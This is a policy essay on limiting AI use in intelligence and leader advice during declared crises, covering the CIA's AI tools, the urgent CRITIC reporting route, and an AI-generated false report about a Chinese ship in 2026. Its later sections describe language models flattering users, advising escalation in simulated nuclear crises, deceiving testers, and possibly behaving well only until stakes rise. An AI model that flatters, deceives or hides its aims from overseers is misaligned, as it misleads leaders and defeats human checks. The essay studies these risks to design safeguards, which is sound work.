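# Restricting AI in intelligence and advice to leaders during declared crises

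## How intelligence reaches leaders in a crisis and where AI is used

Governments run intelligence agencies because presidents, ministers and commanders cannot watch other states themselves. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes this as delegation in the September 2026 article *AI and Expertise*. Leaders hand the work of collecting and interpreting information to a service with the spies, satellites and specialists to do both.

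The agencies now use AI for part of that work, including translating intercepted calls, sorting images, condensing documents and drafting text that leaders may read. In a crisis, a leader may act on an error in this material within hours, often leaving less time to catch it than on an ordinary day. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the US military had a close call over a Chinese ship in spring 2026 after AI helped produce a false report.

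One proposal is to tighten the rules on AI during a declared crisis, meaning a period that an authorised official has formally designated as a crisis. A human-only channel would give leaders information or advice that no AI system has drafted, selected, summarised or altered, within stated limits. A provenance requirement would attach to each item a record of where it came from and what people and machines did to it on the way. A mandatory cross-check would require staff to compare an AI summary (a text in which an AI system condenses or combines source material) with its sources or with separate evidence before passing it on. No government has publicly adopted a rule that restricts AI use when someone declares a crisis, though several parts of the proposal already exist. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States.

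### One report, from collection to decision

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, records a phone call in which two officers discuss moving a missile unit towards a border.

People choose the targets for collection, such as which phone line to record, and case officers of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruit human sources. Ewbank (2024), who ran digital innovation at the CIA until early 2024, describes in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* how AI is already used to identify possible sources and to reconstruct the digital habits of people the agency might recruit. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, likewise reports that the most advanced models are changing how case officers work. Collection could miss whatever the software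 does not suggest, and no later check can recover a call that nobody recorded.

The recording then needs translating and sorting. At this point it is raw reporting, material close to its source that no analyst has yet assessed. Linguists used to do most of this work. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes NSA software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort through millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant ones. The software might translate "we could move" as "we will move", an error a linguist can catch by replaying the call. It might also rank the call so low that nobody knows to replay it.

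An analyst who does receive the call compares it with satellite images, agents' reports and the unit's past behaviour to judge whether the unit is leaving for an exercise, bluffing or preparing to attack. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, describes this sensemaking as the core of the job: forming hypotheses, judging between rival interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing dissent into the open. AI can find and summarise related reports, and the CIA plans to have it help draft the key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an assessment. This saves time, but analysts who used to start with a question may now start by editing an answer, and may never properly consider whether the unit is leaving for an exercise.

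Review and coordination come next. Colleagues and other agencies challenge the draft, someone validates the sourcing, and a manager approves the product. The result is finished intelligence, an assessment written for decision-makers. AI has shortened this stage much less than the earlier ones. An analyst may get machine-made correlations in seconds and still wait hours or days for coordination and approval, as The Cipher Brief's article points out. The CIA wants AI to compare drafts with its tradecraft standards, the agency's rules for sound analysis. This can catch a missing confidence level, but it is less able to replace a colleague at another agency who knows, for example, that the unit exercises every spring.

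Even without AI, a finished intelligence document leaves out much of the analyst's reasoning. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* lists the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed among the things lost. The article treats AI as a remedy, because good tools could record each step in a searchable log that others can audit. This is an argument against removing AI from the whole chain during a crisis, because doing so could also remove the best record of how a judgment was reached.

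A briefer then presents the assessment to the leader, in the United States often through the President's Daily Brief, and can answer questions or mention that the analysts disagreed. Some leaders may soon ask an AI system instead. The Cipher Brief's article describes a hypothetical commander or ambassador who, in the half hour before a meeting, asks an AI system for an updated threat picture and tests an assumption against other scenarios. The article says elements of this exist today. The leader gets answers faster and can ask follow-up questions at any time, but the answers depend on how the leader phrases the questions, and no briefer is there to point out when a question is the wrong one.

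The last stage is the decision, when a leader or military staff may use a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information or proposes options but leaves the decision to a person. The best-known recent case is closer to targeting than to presidential advice. In Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day American air campaign against Iran in 2026, AI combined targeting data in support of strikes on roughly 13,000 targets, according to the same article. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), insists that only people can decide which path to follow. This leaves open who draws up the options, and a person who makes the final choice may never see one that the software left out.

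In practice, intelligence work returns to earlier steps more often than this sequence suggests, and some people in the profession want to abandon the sequence altogether. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination all run at once as people and AI exchange information in real time. It would then be unclear when a restriction that applies "before dissemination" should take effect.

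### The urgent route

The missile call might bypass most of those reviewers, because the United States has a separate route for urgent news, called CRITIC, short for critical information. Its rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 190, *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in February 2015. Critical information concerns possible threats to national security so significant that the president and the National Security Council must attend to them immediately. The directive's examples include an attack on US forces outside a war zone, the outbreak of a war that touches vital US interests, a cyberattack on command and control, the kidnapping of a world leader and incidents that sharply raise tension along an international border.

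Any US government official in the intelligence agencies may originate such a report. The directive does not require that official to find a second source or get other agencies' agreement first, although detailed handling procedures are in a separate NSA handbook. Under the directive, an official who is unsure whether the information meets the threshold or is valid, or who has no confirmation, should still send the report.

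The bias towards speed is old. A declassified NSA history traces the system to 1958, when a committee recommended that critical information reach the president within ten minutes of being recognised as critical. President Eisenhower accepted the goal that August, although no communications system could meet it at the time. Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a once-secret CIA article, describes the early system as fast but still troubled by persistent faults.

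The ten minutes start at recognition, so AI does most of its work before they begin. If software finds and translates the missile call an hour sooner, the warning comes an hour sooner. A rule requiring people to do all translation could lose that hour without changing the official measure of speed. The directive does not mention AI. A human official has to originate the report, but the text does not prohibit that official from relying on a machine translation or an automatic alert.

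Under the directive, an event that would not normally qualify for this kind of report can do so if it is closely linked to another significant matter, so a crisis widens the range of events that people may report this way. The instruction to send when in doubt also conflicts with any rule that would hold an item back for checking. A mandatory cross-check could still run alongside or after the first alert, but requiring it before the alert would reverse the directive's default. A late warning could do far more harm than a false one that somebody corrects twenty minutes later, though that comparison changes if the leader acts before the correction arrives.

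Finished intelligence gets more protection from review, but reviewers also miss problems. In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products that, according to the CIA (2026), fell short of analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them among hundreds of finished reports covering a decade. Human review is therefore a flawed standard for measuring AI, though it offers several chances to stop an error, while a CRITIC may offer one.

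### Four roles for AI

A crisis rule that simply restricted "AI" would sweep together four jobs with different risks.

The largest use of AI by volume is processing raw material, which means transcribing, translating and sorting it, and recognizing objects in images. Agencies would find this use the hardest to give up, because they could not suddenly find enough linguists to take over millions of intercepts. Errors at this stage also spread furthest, since everyone at later stages works from the same mistranslation.

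Summarising comes next, and the CIA's OSIRIS is the best-documented tool for it. The agency's Open Source Enterprise built OSIRIS for public and commercially available information. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using its annotated summaries and asking its chatbot follow-up questions. The chatbot drew on models from several commercial suppliers. A summary of forty documents omits most of what they contain. Annotations help readers check what a summary includes, but do little to help them notice a fact it left out.

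A system that drafts judgments goes beyond summarising the evidence and proposes what it means, and perhaps how confident the agency should be. It might write that "the government is probably preparing an attack", where a summary would include only that "the officers discussed moving the unit". Advising on options extends the system's role from assessing the adversary's behaviour to considering what the leader should do, such as whether to put forces on alert, and how the adversary might respond.

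These roles are harder to separate in practice than in principle. Ewbank stresses that OSIRIS does not produce analytic products and only helps specialists make sense of a large volume of material. Yet Ewbank also recommends the chatbot for questioning assumptions and exploring alternative scenarios, which is already part of an analyst's reasoning. Within a few minutes, someone can ask the same tool for a summary, then its implications, then possible responses. A rule would therefore have to govern what people use the tools for, which is harder to police than approving or banning whole tools.

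### How far adoption has gone

Only two years ago, the agencies' analytic branches were cautious about generative AI. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that favours faster adoption, found that analytic managers had banned the technology or severely limited it, often to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told reporters that such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", insightful but prone to making things up.

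The CIA's tone has changed since. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms. These will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, test drafts against tradecraft standards and flag trends, but analysts will still do the thinking. All analytic platforms are due to have them within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

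Accounts of that first report conflict. Semafor describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous. But *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary from SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard Ellis speak, credits the milestone to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. If that is right, the product may have been raw reporting rather than an analytic assessment, though a single blog post is weak evidence. None of these accounts identifies the report's subject, its readers or the review it went through. The safest conclusion is that the CIA has tried the technique, and that whether any leader has relied on the result is unknown.

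Firmer evidence that automatic products reach the top of government comes from imagery. The Cipher Brief's article asserts that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. It names no product, but the claim follows a passage on satellite and video analysis, and a first-hand account supports it for imagery. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that his agency was sending out products labelled as machine-generated that had "not been touched by human hands". Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Whitworth wanted combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this when they read the products. A machine-made image product is still very different from a machine-made assessment of an enemy's intentions. Whitworth also said that a human may need to double-check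 the model in some situations, including warning and targeting, which are both central to a crisis.

Other agencies are also adopting AI. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a tool called ChatDIA, and SCSP's summary describes technical teams that put such tools into military commands in as little as three months. An intelligence officer from US Indo-Pacific Command told the same summit that failing to adopt AI carried more risk than adopting it. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief said in September 2026 that AI would do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks. Ratcliffe has promised to take "smart risks" and correct course along the way. He aims to complete most technology purchases within six months, whereas large ones used to take up to two years before security checks began. With tools being adopted this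 quickly, a list of those permitted in one crisis could be out of date by the next.

Officials usually answer worries about these uses of AI by pointing to the people who remain in the process. How much those people protect a leader depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss what it fails to flag. The analyst with the missile call might accept "will move" because the translation reads fluently, or might stop searching for a second call because the software has raised no alert. Speakers at SCSP's summit feared a worse case, in which an adversary has corrupted the AI's confident answer. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, suggested there that analysts experiment widely but keep unrefined output away from policymakers. His advice depends on someone having time to refine the output before it reaches a leader. On the CRITIC route, that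 may be a single official in a hurry, and no one does this for the imagery agency's fully automatic products.

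## How AI errors or slanted advice could steer a crisis already under way

The argument for special crisis rules is that once a crisis is under way, a false report has to mislead fewer people, and for less time. To take a country from calm to war, somebody normally has to persuade intelligence chiefs, a cabinet, a legislature and much of the public, and keep them persuaded for months while doubters look for flaws. Wrong intelligence can survive that scrutiny, as the American claims about Iraqi weapons did between the summer of 2002 and the invasion of March 2003. But those claims had determined political backing, and weapons inspectors, allied governments and some of the administration's own analysts had time to object.

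A crisis removes much of that protection. Forces are in position, each side already suspects the other, and orders may follow a report within hours. In August 1964, two days after North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, US ships reported a second attack. The report was easy to believe because the first attack had been real. The commander on the scene warned the same day that many of the reported contacts looked doubtful, but President Johnson ordered air strikes before midnight in Washington. Within the week, Congress had voted him broad authority to use force. Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, later reviewed the intercepts and concluded that the second attack never happened. People made that mistake without AI, so restricting AI would not have prevented it.

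False reports are more likely to reach leaders when a crisis reduces the number of people who review them. Suppose each reviewer, working independently, catches half of the false reports they see. Six reviewers would let through one in 64, or about 1.6 per cent, while two would let through one in four. To match the six, each of the two would have to catch 87.5 per cent. These figures are invented, and real reviewers share sources and assumptions, so six of them would catch fewer false reports than the calculation implies. People who doubt the need for crisis rules usually point out that leaders read alarming reports more carefully when a mistake could mean war. The calculation gives a rough sense of how much more careful leaders would have to be to make up for the missing reviewers.

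The reply has some merit. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship once they looked closely at the report behind it, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly disbelieved a computer's warning of American missiles. In a Taiwan crisis simulation that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted in 2024, players acting as leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations.

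But extra scrutiny tends to fall on reports that surprise people, and a warning of imminent attack is no surprise when everybody already expects one. Leaders also cannot scrutinise an intercept that software ranked too low to reach them. So the reply is strongest for a startling claim that reaches a senior official with an hour to check it, and weak for a plausible claim or a missing report.

An AI summary that omits the one report of a missile unit leaving its base could reassure a leader who ought to be worried. AI can also calm a crisis. Analytic tools reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent confrontation with India, when observers might have mistaken routine movements for nuclear preparations. A restriction that removed such tools would also remove this benefit.

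Most of AI's influence on a crisis would probably be undramatic. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) worry more about small effects on the many people who inform a leader's decision than about a leader who declares war because a machine delivers a message. The small effects are harder to trace afterwards.

### The Chinese ship report

The closest thing to a test of this argument on the public record is the false report about a Chinese ship that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN that September, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in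 the Middle East, did not immediately comment either.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts CNN's reporting that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest into an AI chatbot. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence held in government databases, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components linked to a nuclear weapons programme.

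A human-only channel could have stopped the error at this first step, but only if its limits on AI covered an analyst's reading of raw reporting. If the channel had begun with the commander's briefing, a person would have passed on the same false information. A crisis declaration that bound only the forces in the war zone also might not have applied to the analyst, because the ship was in the Middle East and the information came from a command based in Hawaii.

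The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. The best moment for a mandatory cross-check was between the two uses of AI, when it was still obvious that the conclusion came from a chatbot. Somebody could have compared it with the manifest and the intercepts. Whether that would have exposed the mistake depends on what the papers contained. If the manifest listed something as vague as "machine parts", the checker would have needed separate evidence, perhaps about the shipper or the buyer.

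The report then circulated. Its readers evidently did not know that the analyst had used AI, because officials discovered this only when they investigated. If provenance records had been required, one attached to the report could have shown every reader that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had confirmed the identification, if nobody had. Either the software would have had to create the record automatically or the analyst would have had to write it, and the analyst may have seen nothing unusual to declare.

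The military then prepared to act. Two of CNN's sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and two described military planes already in the air. A commander with access to a human-only channel could still have asked people who had not used the chatbot to give the intercepts a second reading. But by then, that would have delayed an operation already under way, perhaps while the ship sailed on.

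The discovery came just before the planned boarding. According to CNN's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), "officials dug deeper into the report" that the analyst had put together and found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, which looks like a misreading of CNN's sentence. The difference matters for rule-making because an analyst who catches a personal mistake is a different safeguard from an outsider who reopens the file. On CNN's wording, a late and apparently improvised cross-check caught the error.

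Nobody has publicly explained what made those officials look again. They may have followed a routine procedure, or one sceptical officer may have asked an awkward question. If it was routine, existing practice worked, though with little time left. If it was luck, the episode is much stronger evidence for a mandatory rule. Other gaps in the account also limit what anyone can conclude:

- It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system. A former senior US official told CNN that internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.
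- CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, and did not report where it was bound.
- The public accounts do not include the analyst's prompt, the chatbot's answer or any checks the analyst made.

The last gap weakens a popular diagnosis of the case. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls it an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but an analyst would have produced the same report whether they accepted a fluent answer without looking or checked it against an ambiguous manifest.

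Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gave Keating a more careful account. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," Schneider said, meaning officers who never questioned where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see the source. *The Dangers of Overreliance* (Clark, 2025) had raised the subject the previous August. Clark is a statistician who had earlier been an intelligence officer with several special operations units.

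An earlier case supports Schneider's first point. In the summer of 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American ships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks, until the two governments agreed on an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. The intelligence was as wrong as in 2026, though no chatbot was involved. But the United States was not fighting a war with Iran in 1993, and the dispute could continue until the containers were opened. In 2026 the equivalent of that inspection would have been an armed boarding.

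One of CNN's sources believed the false report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement about something that did not happen. Beijing might have answered a boarding with protests, as it did in 1993. Even so, a confrontation at sea between two nuclear powers over a cargo that did not exist would be serious enough to justify rules to prevent it.

The conditions that produced the report still exist. According to CNN, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at every level of classification, according to The Jerusalem Post. Few of those people will ever write a report that leads to aircraft being launched, but it is hard to predict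 which ones will.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship report and the strike on Minab in Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated data. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their demand that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency has ever met that standard for human errors. The senators' request for unrestricted access is more useful, because an inspector who could read the chatbot's logs could fill most of the gaps above.

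### Language models in simulated crises

Slanted advice can also lead leaders to make bad decisions even when their facts are accurate. It is unclear how much leaders already take such advice from AI. Assaad and Williams knew of no AI decision-support system in use for decisions to resort to force, except indirectly through intelligence collection and analysis. In October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing about President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, lists document retention among the subjects they raised. Retention matters because nobody can later examine a slanted answer that was not kept.

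Assaad and Williams imagine a layered system to show how a slant could build up. One group of models monitors sensor data for departures from peacetime patterns, while another searches intelligence reports, news and transcripts for oddities. Their combined threat analysis goes to the leader and to a third group of models, which proposes strategies. If the sensor models misclassify an exercise as mobilisation, the error reaches the leader twice, in the threat analysis and as an unstated premise of every proposed strategy. The strategies would then appear to confirm the analysis, and the analysis the strategies, because both contain the same error.

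Researchers can't experiment on real crises, so they test language models in simulated ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models act for rival nations and found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios and compared the policies they recommended on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave markedly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A government's choice of model could therefore affect how escalatory the advice its leaders receive is.

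The models also often recommended milder action when the country in the scenario was China or Russia than when it was the United States or Britain. American staff who used such a model both to forecast China's moves and to suggest U.S. moves might expect too little resistance and propose too much force. The researchers did not test this use, but the risk follows from the pattern they found.

The most detailed recent simulation is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games, over 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear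 weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Strategic nuclear attacks also happened, but rarely. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

Payne's result on deadlines is more relevant to crisis rules than the nuclear total. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and won none of them. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent. Crises are full of deadlines, and a staff that had tried the model only on open-ended problems would misjudge how it behaves when time is running out.

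These games are poor evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use. Payne's models played leaders in a contest that somebody could win, with no cabinet to consult, no population at risk and clear signs that it was a game. A real adviser answers questions from a person who can ignore the answers. There were also only 21 games, and developers have since replaced all three models. The simulations can still show that advice varies between models, and that the same model can behave well under one framing of a problem and badly under another. Those findings justify testing a system under crisis conditions before a leader relies on it.

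*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, playing in teams, and language models simulating such teams responded to a fictional US–China crisis. Their responses were broadly similar but differed significantly in particular actions. When the models simulated the discussion inside a team, the imaginary experts agreed too readily, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". The models also changed their choices little when told the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A leader who used AI to rehearse a debate among advisers might therefore hear very little disagreement.

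### Advice that agrees with the leader

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their adversaries, argued in TIME in November 2026 that AI may reflect leaders' own assumptions back to them. Yarhi-Milo's earlier book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) found that leaders tend to read an opponent's intentions through personal impressions and existing beliefs, while intelligence organisations give more weight to military capabilities. These two views can correct each other in a briefing, but a leader who asks a chatbot instead may skip that step.

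The wording of a leader's question can slant the advice. A president who asks "How do we respond without looking weak?" assumes that weakness is the main danger. A system that tends to agree with its user will list well-informed ways to look strong, and may never mention that the other side might be frightened. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly, so chatbots can learn to flatter without anybody intending it.

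A Princeton experiment from February 2026 shows the effect on a small scale. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sequences of numbers, with examples supplied by a chatbot. By default, the chatbot offered examples that fitted whatever rule the person already had in mind. People who saw these examples seldom found the right answer, and the effect, in a passage that Defense One (2026) quotes, was "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". Those who saw examples drawn impartially from the real rule found it about five times as often.

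Participants in the experiment worked on a number puzzle with only the chatbot to consult, whereas presidents have staff, rivals and foreign counterparts who contradict them. The mechanism should still apply when a leader is alone with the tool, such as in the half hour before a meeting. Participants could be misled even if every example they saw was true, because the examples that mattered were missing. Checking an AI summary against its sources would not reveal this problem.

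Defense One also describes a January 2026 study at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, on what the researchers call "cognitive surrender". People who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Flattery makes this worse, particularly for leaders, because people are less likely to check an answer they already agree with.

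Human advisers flatter too, and some have careers to protect. The 19 products that the CIA retracted or revised suggest how slanted human analysis can become. AI differs mainly in being more private and convenient. Human advisers usually flatter in front of colleagues, who may object, and they are not available at all hours. AI can also give a leader the opposing case in seconds, without embarrassing anyone. But leaders probably would not ask for it in a crisis, when they most want to settle on a course and act.

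Of the proposed measures, the human-only channel has the best chance of countering flattery by the AI, provided that the people in it form their view before they learn what the AI advised. Provenance records could help modestly if they included the leader's own questions. A national security adviser who saw that every question assumed hostile intent could ask one that did not.

### Error, tampering and a model's own aims

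False or slanted output can have very different causes, and the public evidence is stronger for some than for others. Some errors are unintended: a system misreads a document, works from old data or fills a gap with invented information. If CNN's sources are right about the ship, such errors have occurred in government use. The reported use of outdated data at Minab is the same kind of error.

Tampering means that an adversary deliberately causes the error, for example by planting false material where the system will find it or by interfering with the system itself. An adversary could also mislead a leader directly by sending them a deepfake. Intelligence officials discuss tampering as a serious threat, with good reason, since states have long fed each other false information. No government has publicly confirmed that an adversary misled its leaders by corrupting an AI system.

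A model with aims of its own would slant its output towards a result that neither its developers nor its users wanted. Researchers have seen models deceive people in tests designed to look for such behaviour. There is no public case of a model doing this in intelligence work or advice to a government.

The absence of public cases is weaker evidence here than it would be in aviation or medicine, because the work is secret, agencies have no common standard for checking AI output, and each of the three causes could leave the same trace. If somebody had planted false shipping data for the chatbot to find, the report about the Chinese ship would have looked the same. Nothing public suggests that this happened, and CNN's sources describe a plain misidentification. To rule out the other causes, an investigator would need the prompt, the sources the system retrieved and the model version. That is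 a practical reason to keep provenance records even when no reader has time to look at them.

The causes also differ in timing. Honest errors occur in peacetime as well as in crises, so an agency can count them in ordinary work and roughly estimate what to expect, allowing for the unusual inputs a crisis brings. An adversary has good reason to wait until a false report would do the most damage, and then to choose a claim the victim is already inclined to believe. A model with aims of its own might likewise behave well while the stakes were low. A clean peacetime record is therefore fair evidence about honest error but poor evidence about deliberate manipulation by an adversary or a model.

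If accidental error were the only concern, agencies could deal with much of the problem before a crisis by testing their tools and banning unreliable ones all year round. The analyst's chatbot might have failed such a test at any time. Tampering is a stronger reason for rules that tighten during a declared crisis, because the attack may come only then, through a tool that has passed every test.

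## Deciding when restrictions apply: declarations, existing rules and waivers

An adversary who has tampered with an AI tool may wait for a crisis before exploiting it, so tighter rules for crises need to be in force by the time one begins. Officials may struggle to impose them in time because they disagree about when a crisis has begun and may have reasons not to declare one. Some of the most consequential advice also reaches a leader before any declaration.

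### What a crisis rule has to specify

With no published rule to examine, an invented one can show what its drafters would have to decide:

> For 14 days after the defence secretary designates a crisis with a named country, nobody in the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or the National Security Council staff may send the president an AI-drafted judgment about that country's intentions or an AI-proposed response. Machine translation and image sorting may continue. The president may extend the period or end it early.

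The defence secretary hears early about military danger but has a reason to delay declaring a crisis, because the secretary's own department would lose some of its AI tools. Letting the director of national intelligence declare a crisis too would make a late declaration less likely but an unnecessary one more likely.

The hypothetical rule lets the secretary decide what counts as a sign of a crisis. A list of signs, such as an embassy evacuation, a mobilisation near a border or an attack on US forces, would give a worried subordinate something to cite. But a dispute over a single ship might not match anything on the list.

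Exempting translation and sorting keeps the rule workable, but it also means the rule won't block a mistranslated call. The rule also allows AI summaries, because it bans only drafted judgments and proposed responses.

Fourteen days would have covered the most dangerous part of the Cuban missile crisis, but not all of the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026. The most dangerous part of the missile crisis lasted from the morning of 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 28 October, when Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them.

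The power to end the restriction is the most awkward part, because the rule protects the president. A presidential directive binds staff, but the president can rescind it, or consult a chatbot while it is still in force. Congress could write the rule into law, though a law about how presidents take advice would meet constitutional objections. A crisis rule can therefore control what staff send the president far better than what the president chooses to consult.

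### Declarations, automatic triggers and permanent rules

A formal declaration requires a named person to judge that the restriction is needed, and that person can fit it to the crisis. But the declaration can come too late. In 1962 Kennedy kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days, until he announced it on television on 22 October. By then he had already chosen a naval blockade over an air strike. If restrictions had depended on a public declaration, they would not have covered that choice, which was the decision that most needed protecting.

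A secret designation would avoid that delay, but thousands of analysts might need to know about it to obey it. Even a secret designation would come too late to cover the first warning, which is often the reason for declaring a crisis. If software ranks that warning too low for anyone to read, leaders may not declare a crisis until the attack.

Leaders may also hesitate to declare a crisis because a declaration signals alarm. In October 1973 the United States raised its forces' alert level to DEFCON 3, partly so that Moscow would notice and stay out of the Arab–Israeli war. A leader trying to calm a crisis wants to avoid sending such a signal. Restricting AI is far less threatening than readying bombers, but an adversary who detects the restrictions may suspect that bombers are being readied too. Agencies could weaken the signal by rehearsing the restrictions several times a year, so that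 activating them would look routine.

An automatic trigger removes the temptation to delay the restrictions. They could take effect whenever the military alert level rises, and their scope could depend on each command's level, since commands can be at different levels. In October 1962 Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 while most other US forces stayed at DEFCON 3. But alert levels measure how ready forces are to fight, which is a poor guide to how easily someone could mislead a leader. A hostage-taking or a cyberattack might not change the alert level at all.

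Automatic triggers also misfire. On 9 November 1979 computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the warning sensors directly and found no attack. If an automatic rule had existed, it might have withdrawn AI tools while staff were checking the warning. One such interruption would do little harm, but after repeated ones people would learn to work around the rule. An adversary could also set off the trigger by staging a mobilisation in order to slow American staff down.

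Urgent CRITIC reports would trigger the restrictions too often, although they have the advantage of being fast and secret. It is right to send a warning when in doubt, but doubt is too low a threshold for changing how several agencies work.

Suspicion about a particular system is a narrower trigger, and the United States already has a version of it. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems, may direct an agency to take any lawful action to protect such a system from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The committee could presumably use that power to take a chatbot out of service if it suspected tampering, even if no crisis had been declared. The power is less suited to a chatbot that no one has tampered with but that flatters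 its user or misreads a document.

Permanent rules need no trigger, so they cannot start late or reveal that the government sees a crisis, and staff already know them when one begins. But agencies have to follow them every day and will tolerate them only where compliance takes little effort, as with a line on a report that discloses the use of AI. A second team of analysts working without AI is too expensive to run on every subject all year. Low-effort measures therefore belong in permanent rules, and declarations are useful mainly for expensive measures such as the second team.

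Declared restrictions can become permanent by accident. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostages in Tehran. American law ends such an emergency after a year unless the president continues it, but every president since has renewed this one, and renewal has become a formality. An AI restriction that lasted for years would accumulate exemptions until few people followed it. An early expiry date would help if each renewal needed new written reasons from an official who had not signed the original declaration.

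### Which crisis the Chinese ship belonged to

When the false report about the Chinese ship circulated in spring 2026, the United States was at war with Iran but had not declared a crisis with China. The invented rule would probably not have applied. A declaration naming Iran might not have covered a report about a Chinese ship's cargo, and no one had an obvious reason to declare a crisis with China. The report also went to military officials, while the rule covers only what staff send to the president.

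If the declaration had named every country that the war might draw in, there would have been a case for including China, Russia, Pakistan and the Gulf states. The rule would then have applied to a large share of the government's analysts, making it nearly as burdensome as a permanent one.

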